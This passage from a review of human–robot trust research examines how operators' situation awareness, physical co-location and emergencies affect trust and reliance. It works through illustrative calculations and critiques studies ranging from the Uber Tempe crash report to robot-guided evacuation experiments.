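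If she notices every error, *d* is 1 and she correctly puts the robot's reliability at 80%. If she notices half, *d* is 0.5 and she puts reliability at 90%. She knows she would get 88% of the turns right by hand, and she chooses whichever option seems better.

| Share of errors she notices | Reliability she perceives | Who drives | Wrong turns in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | the operator | 12 |
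| 80% | 84% | the operator | 12 |
| 50% | 90% | the robot | 20 |
| 20% | 96% | the robot | 20 |

Her perception of the robot changes gradually as *d* falls, but her choice changes only when *d* drops below 0.6. She then wrongly leaves the robot in charge, which causes eight extra wrong turns in every 100. An interface could therefore get slightly worse several times without affecting reliance, until one more small decline changes reliance completely.

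Missed errors also make robots look more alike. If the operator notices half of all errors, a robot that is right 95% of the time seems right 97.5% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time seems right 80% of the time. This halves the apparent difference between them, from 35 percentage points to 17.5. The operator overestimates the less reliable robot more, and her trust has poor resolution, in Lee and See's terms.

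The example assumes that only the turns matter, that all wrong turns are equally bad, and that poor awareness doesn't affect her own driving. If it does, as in the earlier rubble example, leaving the robot in charge may be the right choice even though she overestimates the robot. Something like this may have happened in the slalom, where people with poor awareness trusted the robot more and also divided control better.

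The assumption that she knows her own success rate is less obvious but just as important. Suppose she also misses half of her own errors. She then believes she gets 94% of turns right by hand and the robot gets 90%, so she correctly decides to drive. With these numbers, poor awareness leads her to the wrong choice only if her chance of noticing a robot error is less than 60% of her chance of noticing one of her own. That could easily happen, because she has to watch the picture while she is driving but can look away while the robot is driving.

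One trained user kept a distant robot in full autonomy through many collisions, which looks like misuse. The user may not have noticed most of the collisions, may have noticed them all but expected to hit even more things driving by hand, or may have been too busy with another task to take over. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter could pause the task shortly after a collision and ask whether the robot had just hit anything. Operators who answer no need a better display of collisions. A better display would do little for those who answer yes, and the experimenter should ask them how well they think they would drive the robot themselves.

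### When poor awareness lowers trust

An operator who can't see the robot's surroundings may also mistake correct behaviour for an error. The robot that stopped in front of clear Plexiglas did the right thing, but its operator saw no obstacle and took over.

The equation needs one more term to include such mistakes. If *f* is the share of the robot's correct turns that the operator takes for errors, then:

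perceived reliability = 1 − 0.2*d* − 0.8*f*

Suppose again that she notices half of the real errors. If she also mistakes 10 of the 80 correct turns for errors, *f* is 0.125 and she perceives a reliability of 80%. Her trust is then well calibrated, but only by luck, because her two kinds of mistake cancel out. If she mistakes 20 correct turns for errors, she perceives a reliability of 70% and undertrusts the robot.

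The more reliable the robot, the fewer misjudgements it takes to lower trust in it. A robot that is right 95 times in 100 makes only five errors, so an operator who misses half of them overcounts its correct turns by just 2.5. If she also mistakes more than 3% of its correct turns for errors, she counts more errors than it made and undertrusts it. A poor view should therefore tend to raise trust in robots that make many errors and lower trust in robots that often do correct but puzzling things. People had few chances to misread correct behaviour in the slalom because its boxes were labelled, but they would have many with a search robot that keeps backing away from things they can't see.

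Damage can lower trust in a similar way. If a robot comes back from an autonomous run with a broken camera, the operator knows that something went wrong but not what. She may blame the software even if a falling brick broke the camera. A good recording would help her identify the real cause, and in this case better awareness would raise her trust.

Some people may also become anxious when they can't tell where the robot is, whether or not they think it has made a mistake. Anxiety could lower both their trust in the robot and their self-confidence, and if the two fell equally, reliance would not change, as in the earlier example of delay. The slalom probably caused little such anxiety, because participants were guaranteed $10 of a possible $30 and the software kept the robot from hitting anything in full autonomy. The slalom result may not apply to an operator whose robot could fall through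 a floor, since she has much more to worry about.

### Out of the loop

Trust can also affect awareness. An operator who trusts a robot has less reason to watch it. If she watches it less, she knows less about its situation and misses more of its errors, which keeps her trust high.

To continue the illustration, suppose the operator at first notices eight in ten of the robot's errors. She estimates its reliability at 84% and prefers to drive by hand. After a long, easy corridor, she decides that the robot needs little supervision and starts reading messages while it drives. She now notices only four in ten errors, estimates its reliability at 92% and lets it keep driving. Neither the robot nor the interface has changed. She could make the same misjudgement with an excellent display if she stopped looking at it.

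Researchers call people in this position *out of the loop*. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), with a navigation task in which an expert system helped people make decisions. When the system failed, people who had depended on it took longer to decide for themselves, and the slower decisions were associated with poorer situation awareness. The problem was less severe when people had kept some control over the decisions.

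Endsley and Kiris found that automation reduced people's understanding of the information in front of them but not their perception of it. The researchers attributed this mainly to the change from actively making decisions to passively monitoring them. Trust can therefore explain only part of the problem. An operator who distrusts the automation and watches the screen constantly may still understand less than one who is driving, because she hasn't had to work out what to do next.

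Asking operators to make some of the decisions, such as which room to search next, might do more to prevent overtrust than telling them to trust the robot less. Such a warning might make them look at the screen more often, but it won't necessarily help them understand what they see.

Experiments with robots suggest that automation can improve some kinds of awareness while harming others. *Effects of automation on situation awareness in controlling robot teams* (2011) reviews a series of experiments in which one person controlled several robots. When software planned the robots' paths, operators became better at detecting targets and marking their locations, but the timing of their actions suggested they had become slightly less aware of where the robots were. That trade-off may be worthwhile if the aim is to find survivors and the robots are in no danger, but it would be a bad one if the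 operator had to rescue a stuck robot.

Who switches modes also matters. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* compares robots that switched themselves between teleoperation and autonomous driving with robots whose operators did the switching, while the operators also had a second task. When the robot switched, the work was more efficient and the operator's workload was lower, but situation awareness was worse. Endsley and Kiris's explanation fits this result well, because an operator who chooses the mode must think about what the robot is facing. However, the study measured perceived awareness, and people can't report what they don't know they have missed. The actual loss of awareness could be larger than the loss in the ratings, or smaller if operators merely felt less involved.

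### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving the car, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. This account comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

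The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles per hour. Its system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 110 metres away. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its designers allowed its brakes to handle. They had not allowed the system to use emergency braking just to reduce the force of an unavoidable crash, and relied on the operator to step in.

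The operator was looking down towards her mobile phone until about one second before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the collision. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, which means monitoring a machine too little because it seems to be working well.

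Uber had also switched off the car's original collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving, without fully replacing what they did. The NTSB found that the company had failed to recognise the risk of complacency and take effective measures against it, and that it had supervised its operators inadequately. The operator's trust therefore explains only part of what went wrong. The company had designed a system that relied on her attention in emergencies but gave her very little to do the rest of the time.

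The crash shows how quickly missing awareness can become dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that trust caused the loss. Investigators could record where the operator looked, but nobody had measured her trust, and people also look at their phones while driving ordinary cars. Recordings from inward-facing cameras, like the one in this car, could help test the explanation. If the same operators looked away much more often when the system was driving than when they were, automation would be the likely cause. To find out whether trust was involved, researchers would also need to check whether the operators who trusted the system most looked away most.

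The operator in Tempe was inside the vehicle on a lit street and could have seen the road through the windscreen by looking up. A remote operator, by contrast, may lack awareness because the interface doesn't show enough. Both would miss the robot's errors, but better cameras would help only the remote operator.

### Separating reliability, trust and awareness

Trust and awareness can each affect the other, so it is hard to tell which comes first. In the University of Illinois dissertation *"Good Enough" Agents*, Rodriguez (2023) examined both using a simulated chase, in which each of 104 participants worked with two AI teammates to catch a moving target. Rodriguez varied how reliable the teammates were and measured what participants thought of them, individual differences between participants, and how well the team did.

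Rodriguez used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of teammates' reliability on performance passed through other factors. Unreliable teammates might reduce performance directly by missing the target. They might also reduce it indirectly, because the person stops trusting them and chases the target alone, or watches them so closely that she loses track of the target. Rodriguez found that trust, situation awareness and individual differences all played a part in linking the teammates' reliability to performance.

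This is evidence that a model with reliability and trust but no awareness leaves something out. But Rodriguez controlled the teammates' reliability and only measured trust and awareness, so trust may have changed awareness, awareness may have changed trust, or a third factor such as skill at the game may have changed both. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by hiding the teammates' positions from some participants, which should affect awareness directly, and by misleading others about the teammates' reputation before the chase, which should affect trust.

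In another of the dissertation's experiments, 119 people made decisions in a chase with different versions of a robot. Lower reliability could unexpectedly help them calibrate their trust, because they recognised several of the robot's errors.

A short calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose an operator notices half of a robot's errors and watches it take 20 turns. If the robot is right 95% of the time, she has a 60% chance of noticing no errors. If it is right 80% of the time, the chance is only 12%. She may easily conclude that the better robot never fails, but she would soon learn to be careful with the worse one.

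Rodriguez suggests that designers could use reliability to encourage calibrated trust. But making a robot less reliable so that people expect errors means accepting more of them. In most cases it would be better to keep the robot reliable and show the operator recordings of its past failures before she starts, so that she knows what its errors look like without experiencing many of them.

### Giving operators more information

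If poor awareness raises trust by hiding errors, better awareness should lower trust in an unreliable robot. Researchers have tested many displays meant to improve awareness, but few have measured awareness and trust together.

In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), people used a mobile robot to search an arena for disaster victims. The robot could follow a planned route by itself, or the operator could take over and drive. In one of two five-minute trials, the interface also displayed scores between 0 and 1 for signs of human activity (such as scattered belongings), radiation, and noise in the laser readings the robot used to navigate. A sound warned the operator when a score rose. Throughout both trials, participants also had to decide whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes were identical or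 mirror images.

The scores lowered workload and helped participants switch modes faster when the situation changed. Participants also trusted their own awareness more (p = 0.031). Their trust in the system did not change significantly (p = 0.080), though with only 14 people in the analysis, the experiment could have missed a real change. Trust in one's own awareness can rise without trust in the system, because the same display may make an operator feel that she knows what is going on and show her that the robot's laser is failing.

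Ruan and colleagues didn't test participants on what was happening in the arena, so the results don't show that participants knew more. Participants may have switched faster because of the warning sound, especially since the researchers had recommended switching to teleoperation when signs of people appeared. Each version of the interface also had its own arena layout, which may explain some of the differences. The team ran 12 comparisons without adjusting for the number of tests, and none of the results would pass a standard correction. They describe the work as exploratory, which seems right.

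When the scores were on the screen, participants who trusted the system more tended to drive by hand more. They may have been driving because they believed the system's warnings. If so, they were relying on the system, and a log that records only the driving mode would misclassify them as not relying on it.

*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) tested awareness much more carefully but didn't measure trust. Thirty people took part in a simulated rescue with a four-legged robot in a room full of tables, chairs and boxes. The robot went ahead to find the stations where participants had to solve word puzzles. Half the participants followed it on a phone map. The other half wore augmented-reality glasses, which drew the robot's path on the floor and marked its position with a red sphere overhead that stayed visible through obstacles. The glasses also displayed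 a small map, and both interfaces gave the same information.

The researchers froze the task three times and asked SAGAT-based questions about the robot and the surroundings. Before the first freeze, a remote-controlled car drove across the participant's path. Before the second, the participant was approaching an obstacle at head height. Before the third, another person walked into the area while looking at a phone.

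People with the glasses were better at perceiving the robot. At the first freeze, 13 of 15 knew where it was relative to them, compared with 7 of 15 in the phone group. That difference was significant, but the differences on the other two perception questions about the robot were not, so the advantage may be limited to a particular kind of situation. The glasses didn't reliably help people understand what the robot was doing or predict what it would do next. They made no significant difference on any of the nine questions about the surroundings.

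Eye tracking suggests why. People with the glasses spent less time looking at their small map than the phone group spent looking at the phone, but much of the attention this freed went to the graphics on the floor and above the robot rather than to the room. A person looking straight at a path on the floor can pay no attention to the table she is about to hit with her head.

People with the glasses also agreed less strongly that the interface drew their attention away from the real environment (3.6 out of 5, compared with 4.33). They were slightly more confident that they would notice unexpected changes (3.0 compared with 2.47), although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Their answers about the surroundings did not justify extra confidence. If the difference is real, the glasses made people feel more aware of the room without improving their awareness, and people who feel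 well informed have less reason to check what the robot is doing.

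## Does being in the same place as the robot change trust?

The people who wore augmented-reality glasses shared a room with their robot, while the slalom participants saw the course only through their robot's camera. Desai and colleagues argued in 2009 that a model of trust should include this difference. But being in the same place as a robot can mean seeing the machine itself instead of a picture of it, watching it work without depending on its camera, or being close enough to be hurt by it. Researchers also call human operators "co-located" when they sit together while their robots are far away. Each of these could affect trust for a different reason.

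| What differs | What could change trust |
|---|---|
| The robot is in the room or on a screen | its social influence on the person |
| The operator is beside the robot or far away | her evidence of how well it performs |
| The robot can or cannot reach the person | her risk of injury |
| Two operators sit together or apart | how easily they coordinate |

The effects can also work against each other. Suppose the operator follows her tracked robot into the damaged building. She can now see the rubble under its tracks, so she notices more of its mistakes and her trust becomes better calibrated. But she also has to worry about the robot sliding back onto her foot, which may make her trust it less even though she has learned nothing new about how well it drives.

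### A robot in the room and a robot on a screen

Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues published a well-known experiment on physical presence in 2011. According to Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019), in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, 59 people moved books with a humanoid robot called Nico, which was either in the room with them or on a live video feed. Separate tasks tested greetings, cooperation, trust and personal space. In the trust task, Nico asked participants to throw books away.

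People were more likely to carry out the robot's odd request when Nico was in the room than when it appeared on a screen. They also gave it more personal space and rated the interaction more positively. They greeted the robot and otherwise cooperated with it readily in both cases, so its presence seems to have mattered most when the request was odd. A version of the video with extra three-dimensional information made the robot's gestures clearer but produced the same results, so it is unlikely that people refused the robot on the screen only because they couldn't tell where it was pointing.

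People were more likely to throw the books away when Nico was in the room, which may be a sign of trust, but they also kept a greater distance from it, which could be a sign of distrust. One explanation is that they treated Nico more like a person when it was in the room, so they did it a favour and avoided standing too close. Another explanation for the distance is that a robot on a screen can't bump into anyone, so people have no reason to walk around it.

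Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experimental works that compared physical robots with virtual agents. Robots were more persuasive when they were in the room than when they were on a screen, and people viewed them more positively and performed better with them. But people responded similarly to robots and virtual agents when both were on a screen. Li concluded that people respond to a robot's presence, and that having a physical body makes little difference if the robot is elsewhere.

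Li assessed the direction of each result without combining the sizes. Deng and colleagues give the direction of the results for 65 comparisons, treating separate experiments in one publication as separate comparisons. Counting the entries in their tables gives these totals:

| Physical robot compared with virtual one | Better | No different | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance (52 comparisons) | 38 | 11 | 3 |
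| Quality of the interaction (57 comparisons) | 42 | 8 | 7 |

This count is weaker support for physical robots than it looks, because it gives three older adults in one experiment as much weight as 457 people in another. The three older adults did better with the physical robot on both measures, while the 457 people did better with it on the task but had a worse interaction. Bainbridge and colleagues' 59 participants also seem to be counted three times, since the tables list their experiment as three comparisons of 59 people each.

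In a more recent analysis, *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) combined effect sizes from experiments that compared a robot in the room with the same kind of robot on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no significant difference in how humanlike the robot seemed, how strongly people felt its presence, or how engaged they were. They concluded that virtual robots are a viable alternative to physical ones for research.

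This conclusion is stronger than their data support. For the feeling of presence, the pooled correlation had a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.16, which includes both no effect and a fairly large one. Results also varied between experiments by more than chance would explain, so physical presence may matter in some settings and not in others. None of the three outcomes was trust, although Esterwood and colleagues describe all three as influences on it.

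A meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues found that physical robots did better on objective measures but not on people's own ratings. If that pattern holds for trust, a robot's presence would change people's behavior more than their opinion of the robot.

In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (Powers, Kiesler and colleagues, 2007), people answered questions about their health from a robot in the room, a remote robot on a screen, or a computer agent. They felt most positive about the robot in the room but disclosed the least to it, perhaps because admitting to bad habits is more embarrassing in front of something that feels like another person. More social influence therefore doesn't always lead to more cooperation, although Bainbridge and colleagues' participants did comply more with the robot's requests when it was present.

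### Does doing what a robot asks show trust?

Some researchers treat compliance with the request to throw books away as a direct measure of trust. *Virtual reality check*, for example, cites an early report of the experiment as evidence that people tend to trust a real robot more than one on a screen.

There is a reasonable argument for using compliance as a measure of trust. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* defines compliance as doing something because someone asked, with the option to refuse. People can decline a request they think is foolish, so those who agree presumably believe there is a good reason for it. Researchers can also observe compliance without a questionnaire.

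But people also comply to avoid the awkwardness of refusing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant thinks the robot's request to throw the books away has a 30% chance of being justified. She counts complying as a gain of one point if the request is justified and a loss of one point if it isn't, so the expected value of complying is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points. If the awkwardness of refusing loses her 0.2 points when the robot is on a screen and 0.5 points when it is in the room, she should refuse the robot on the screen but comply with the one in the room, even though she trusts both equally little.

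This kind of compliance may not even be reliance. Someone who relies on a robot lets it help with something she wants to do, but the participants had no reason of their own to get rid of the books.

In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) studied compliance with a more ordinary request. Sixty people practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, while a coach told them how many they had identified correctly. The coach was a woman, a small humanoid robot called Nao, or a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner with a camera on top. The coach was either next to the participant or on live video from an adjacent room. Each of the six combinations had ten participants.

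Participants could practise until they felt ready for a test. The first four times they tried to move on, however, the coach urged them to keep practising, in words adapted from Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. Haring and colleagues measured how long participants continued between their first attempt to move on and their fifth, when the practice ended. (There was no test.)

People continued for an average of 936 seconds when the coach was in the room and 700 seconds when it was on video. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054), but became marginally so after adjusting for how long each person had practised beforehand (p = 0.047). The number of images people examined did not differ significantly (p = 0.18). These averages include the human coach, so they don't isolate the effect of having a robot in the room. People continued for 1,292 seconds with the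 human, 574 with Nao and 588 with the Roomba.

Several details of the study make it doubtful that people continued because they trusted the coach's judgement. The researchers invented the scores shown after every 25 images and set each one slightly above the pass mark. The coach itself called the participant's performance adequate by the third attempt and sufficient by the fourth. Some participants talked back to the robot in strong language. Among those with a robot coach, more conscientious people continued for longer (r = 0.37), but this might mean they were used to finishing what they started.

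Other people have complied with requests when trust in a robot could not have been the reason. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, all but three participants agreed to hit a robot, and 44 got up to do it without protest. When asked why, they mentioned authority, curiosity about how a "shatterproof" robot would break, a desire to smash something, and the belief that hitting it was a necessary part of the experiment. People asked to throw away a few books in a laboratory could have complied for that last reason too.

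Trust can also fall without affecting compliance. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had people meet a home companion robot that either worked correctly or made mistakes. The robot then asked them to do unusual things. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and trustworthy, but its mistakes did not substantially affect whether they did what it asked. Compliance depended more on the request itself, including whether they could undo the result.

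These results suggest the book experiment is better evidence of social influence than of trust. To measure trust more directly, an experimenter could adapt the bets that Violette and colleagues used with their videos of a robot arm. After the robot asks the participant to throw away the books, she would privately bet part of her payment on whether the request was a mistake. If people threw away more books when the robot was in the room but bet the same amount on it being right, its presence would have changed their behaviour without changing their trust.

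### An operator beside the robot

In the experiments on physical presence, participants who are not in the room with the robot watch it over a video link. A remote operator usually looks out through the robot's own camera and may never see the robot. Li's survey is therefore poor evidence on whether an operator would trust the robot more if she walked beside it.

In the arrow-maze experiment by Mason and colleagues, 12 people walked beside their robot. They could see the arrows on the ground, and the mazes, about three metres square, were simple enough to solve without help. The robot gave bad advice in the two middle runs. In one, it recommended a needlessly long route, and in the other, it led the participant to a dead end or around a loop before correcting itself.

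Participants ignored 38 of the robot's 514 directions, or about 7%. This low figure depends on how the robot responded when someone disobeyed. Once a participant left the recommended route, the experimenter who was secretly choosing the directions changed them to suit the participant's new position.

A participant might reject the robot's route at the first junction and take her own, which has eight more junctions. If the robot then directs her along her own route and she follows it, she ignores one of its nine directions (11%). If it keeps telling her to turn around, she ignores all nine (100%), even though her judgement of the robot's original route is the same.

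The results look different when counted by run. Participants ignored an average of 0.8 of the robot's directions per run across 48 runs (twelve people with four runs each). Some runs probably had several refusals and many had none, but if the refusals had been spread evenly, people would have ignored a direction in most runs.

Most participants rated their trust in the robot above 7 out of 10 after the first run. Bad advice lowered their trust, but the average never dropped below the middle of the scale. They also ignored more directions in the runs with bad advice, though this change wasn't statistically significant either. Trust later recovered, though not quite fully. Several people gave the robot a 10 after the first run and nobody did after the last, although the advice was equally good.

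Being next to the robot protected people from bad advice less than one might expect. All but one of those given the dead-end route in their second run followed it to the dead end. Mason and colleagues had expected this route to be easier to detect than the long one, but people seemed more suspicious of the long one. The researchers attribute this to the maze ending at its centre, since the dead-end route first took people closer to the centre and the long route took them away from it. If this is right, participants were checking whether the robot was heading in roughly the right direction, although they could have traced the arrows on the ground. Standing beside a robot gives an operator better evidence of its performance, but she still has to look at the relevant part of that evidence.

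The other problem is that nobody in Mason and colleagues' experiment operated the robot from a distance. They based the experiment on the slalom, but they also had the robot give advice instead of driving itself. Any difference in trust between the two experiments could come from that change rather than from being in the same place as the robot.

A remote group would need the same mazes, robot and directions. Even then, two things would change together, because people who leave the room lose both the robot's physical presence and their view of the maze. Adding a second remote group with an overhead picture of the whole maze would separate the two effects. If people with the overhead picture rejected bad advice as often as people beside the robot, and people with only the robot's camera rejected it less often, the view would explain the difference, and a better display could replace being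 there. If people beside the robot still behaved differently from those with the overhead picture, its physical presence would be the likelier explanation.

I expect the view to matter more for a search robot, because remote operators can miss errors that someone at the scene would see immediately.

### A robot close enough to hurt someone

Mason and colleagues' robot was small, and all 12 participants said they felt comfortable around it. Deng and colleagues point out that factories, by contrast, used to keep industrial robots in cages or in areas that workers didn't enter, but that people and robots increasingly share the same space.

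A robot arm that makes one unexpected movement in every thousand might ruin a part, but it can't injure a worker who stands out of its reach. If she stands half a metre away, an arm moving towards her at a quarter of a metre per second takes two seconds to reach her, and one moving at one metre per second takes half a second. If she needs one second to notice the movement and step back, she can avoid the slower arm but not the faster one.

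The arm is equally reliable in all these cases, but an error would do more harm in some than in others. She might sensibly keep her hand on the stop button when the arm moves fast and read a message when it moves slowly. A log would record that she relied on the arm less when it was fast, even though she estimated the chance of an error correctly both times.

Whether this also counts as a change in trust depends on what she expects the robot to do. One of her goals is to go home uninjured. If she thinks the fast arm is more likely to hit her, she rightly trusts it less to help with that goal. If she knows it will stop in time but still feels uneasy, her discomfort is probably better treated as separate from trust, although discomfort and lower trust could easily produce the same answer on a questionnaire.

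George Charalambous, Sarah Fletcher and Philip Webb published a trust scale for industrial robots in 2016. Its ten items are split into three parts, which cover the robot's motion and pick-up speed, how safe it is to work with, and the reliability of the robot and its gripper. This probably makes the scale more sensitive to bodily risk than the Jian scale, which has one item on harmful or injurious outcomes and none on speed. A faster arm can also lower the total score by making people uncomfortable, even if they think it is just as competent. Yagoda and Gillan's scale has a similar problem with its items on the interface. Reporting the three parts of the industrial scale separately would show whether speed had affected people's opinion of the gripper or only their feelings about the motion.

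People may become less worried once they have worked closely with a robot. In *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (Bender, El Faramawy and colleagues, 2021), 15 people carried a table with an autonomous robot in two different arrangements. The robot was designed to help older people with heavy lifting. Completing the task successfully raised people's trust in the robot and their sense that it adapted its behaviour.

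It is hard to tell from this how much closeness contributed to trust. Someone carrying a table with the robot can feel any hesitation in its movement, so she gets better evidence than someone watching from across the room. She also takes a risk, and coming to no harm could reassure her. But people might have come to trust the robot just as much by watching it carry the table with somebody else. This would be easy to test, because one person could carry the table while another watched each successful trial.

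A robot's size might matter too, since a larger machine can do more damage. Haring and colleagues wondered whether Nao and the Roomba had been too small and cute to have much authority, so they repeated the coaching experiment with military cadets and added Baxter, a large humanoid robot with two arms. The coach's resemblance to a human again had only a weak effect on compliance. But this result is about authority more than fear, because a coach that mostly comments on radar images gives people little reason to worry that it will hurt them.

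A transparent barrier might be the cleanest way to isolate the effect of physical risk on trust. A worker would stand at the same distance from a robot arm moving at the same speed, with and without a strong plastic screen between them. She would see and hear the same things in both conditions, but the arm could hit her only when there was no screen. If she trusted the arm more behind the screen, the lower risk of injury would be the likely reason. The experimenter should also ask her to estimate how often the arm makes mistakes. If that estimate stayed the same while she felt safer and used the stop button less, the screen would have changed her reliance on the robot without changing her view of its competence.

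The results of changing the distance or speed alone would be harder to interpret. People who stand closer also get a better view of the arm, and a faster arm makes more movements in the same time, so people see more errors. Either difference could change trust even if nobody was afraid.

### Two operators in one room

The last kind of co-location doesn't involve being near a robot. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 16 people worked in pairs on a simulated nuclear power plant accident. One person in each pair steered a drone with a radiation sensor, and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. They had to find the source of radiation, close a valve, and bring a rescue dummy to safety. Neither robot could do the whole job, and the drone had to stay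 near the ground robot to keep its radio signal.

Each pair did the task in three arrangements. In two of them, both operators saw video from both robots' cameras and the plant's security cameras, sitting together in one and apart in the other. In the third, they sat together, but each saw only the video from their own robot's camera.

| | Together, shared display | Apart, shared display | Together, separate displays |
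|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5.90 | 4.88 | 5.74 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.2 | 57.7 | 42.0 |
| Time to finish, in seconds | 292.8 | 351.6 | 385.1 |
| Collisions per trial | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 91.1% | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| Words spoken | 158 | 250 | 299 |

With the shared display, people trusted more and had a much lower workload when they sat together. They also finished about a minute sooner and had fewer collisions. The word counts fit Kenan and colleagues' suggestion that people in the same room can coordinate by glancing and pointing, whereas people in separate rooms have to put everything into words.

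Pairs who sat together with separate displays were slower than pairs who sat apart, had about as many collisions, and answered fewer questions about the situation correctly. Yet their trust was nearly as high as in the best arrangement. Pan and colleagues' participants seemed to judge the robot arm by how well they and the arm did together. These operators evidently didn't, since their trust would then have been lowest with the separate displays. Their ratings varied instead with whether they sat with their partner.

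Kenan and colleagues don't specify whether people were rating the robots, the interface or each other. The results suggest that feelings about the partner strongly influenced the ratings. Moral trust fell along with performance trust when operators sat apart. Operators had no obvious reason to doubt a drone's morals because a colleague was in another room, but they might well have felt less sure of a colleague they could no longer see. Workload is another possible explanation, since it followed the same pattern as trust, and tired people may give lower ratings to everything.

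The difference in trust is large for such a small study, but the statistics probably overstate its certainty. Kenan and colleagues treated the 16 participants as independent in their analysis, but two partners who had just shared a bad run might well give similar ratings. The study also didn't test operators sitting apart with separate displays, so the results don't show whether a shared display can partly make up for being apart.

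Even with a larger sample, the experiment would not show what happens when someone moves closer to a robot. Both robots existed only in software, so the distance between operator and robot never changed. The operators were never in danger and always depended on cameras. The experiment also did not measure reliance on autonomy, because people steered both robots by hand. To study the effect of distance with pairs, researchers would need a real robot with one partner beside it and the other at a remote display. They could then have the partners swap places and ask each separately about the robot and about the other person.

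## Why do people follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it fail?

Some parts of the environment affect the person rather than the robot's sensors. A fire alarm gives people in the building less time to decide and more to lose if they decide badly, but it doesn't make the robot's map any worse. If danger and time pressure change reliance by themselves, a model that includes the environment only through the robot's success rate won't capture that effect.

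Much of the evidence comes from evacuation experiments by Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner and Ayanna Howard, who began this work at Georgia Tech. Unlike an operator, an evacuee in these experiments can't take the controls or change the robot's mode. She can either rely on the robot by following it or find her own way out.

### Two mazes on a screen

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) simulated office buildings with maze-like corridors and a single exit. People recruited online chose whether to have a robot guide them, then moved through one building using their arrow keys. They chose again before entering a second building with a different layout.

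Good robots went straight to the exit, which took about 30 seconds. Bad ones either wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. Each robot performed the same way in both rounds, though participants didn't know this in advance. The researchers chose these two failures because people in pilot tests were slow to notice others. Some of them followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was.

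In the first experiment, participants could earn a $1 bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and disappeared after 90. In the second experiment, the researchers asked participants to act as they would in a real emergency, and they "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. In each experiment, 90 people used the robot in the first round, and the table shows what they did in the second round.

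| | Bonus, good robot | Bonus, bad robot | Emergency, good robot | Emergency, bad robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the robot again | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |
| Said they trusted it | 24 of 30 | 24 of 60 | 27 of 30 | 22 of 60 |

The share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53 percentage points in both experiments after it failed once. Most people still used it again when only a bonus was at stake, but about half stopped using it in the emergency.

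Stated trust and use were therefore more closely correlated in the emergency (0.745 in the second round) than in the bonus experiment (0.422). Part of the higher correlation could come from pooling good and bad robots, since a good robot raises both trust and use. But the correlation calculated from the counts is still about 0.67 among the 60 people in the emergency whose robot had failed. A more serious problem is that participants answered the trust question after the second round, so some may have based their answer on the choice they had just made.

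Abandoning the bad robot was sensible. The instructions said that about half of people survived without a robot, and someone who started out thinking every success rate was equally likely would give the robot only a one-in-three chance after seeing it fail once. Of the 31 people who used it again, 13 mentioned curiosity. Few people would follow a robot out of curiosity in a real fire, so even fewer might follow a failed robot there.

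The imagined danger also seems to have made people more cautious from the start. In the first round, 70% chose the robot in the emergency, compared with 85% in the bonus experiment, and many said they didn't want to put their life in the hands of a machine. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of danger, because the emergency robot also had arms and a sign, and the deadlines differed. But the result agrees with Riley's finding that people relied less on unreliable automation when errors could have severe consequences.

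### Smoke in a real corridor

The same group then moved the experiment to a real building and got a very different result, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the set-up.

A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led volunteers to a conference room. It took 13 people directly there and another 13 by a roundabout route, which could include entering the wrong room and circling twice. While the volunteers read a magazine article and completed a survey with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Nobody had told the volunteers to expect an emergency. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked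 doorway they had come in through.

All 26 participants followed the robot. If the 13 who had seen it fail had each been as likely to reject it as to follow it, which was roughly the split on screen, the chance of all 13 following would have been 1 in 8,192. Wagner notes in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that evacuees tend to leave through the door they entered by, so the participants also went against a common habit.

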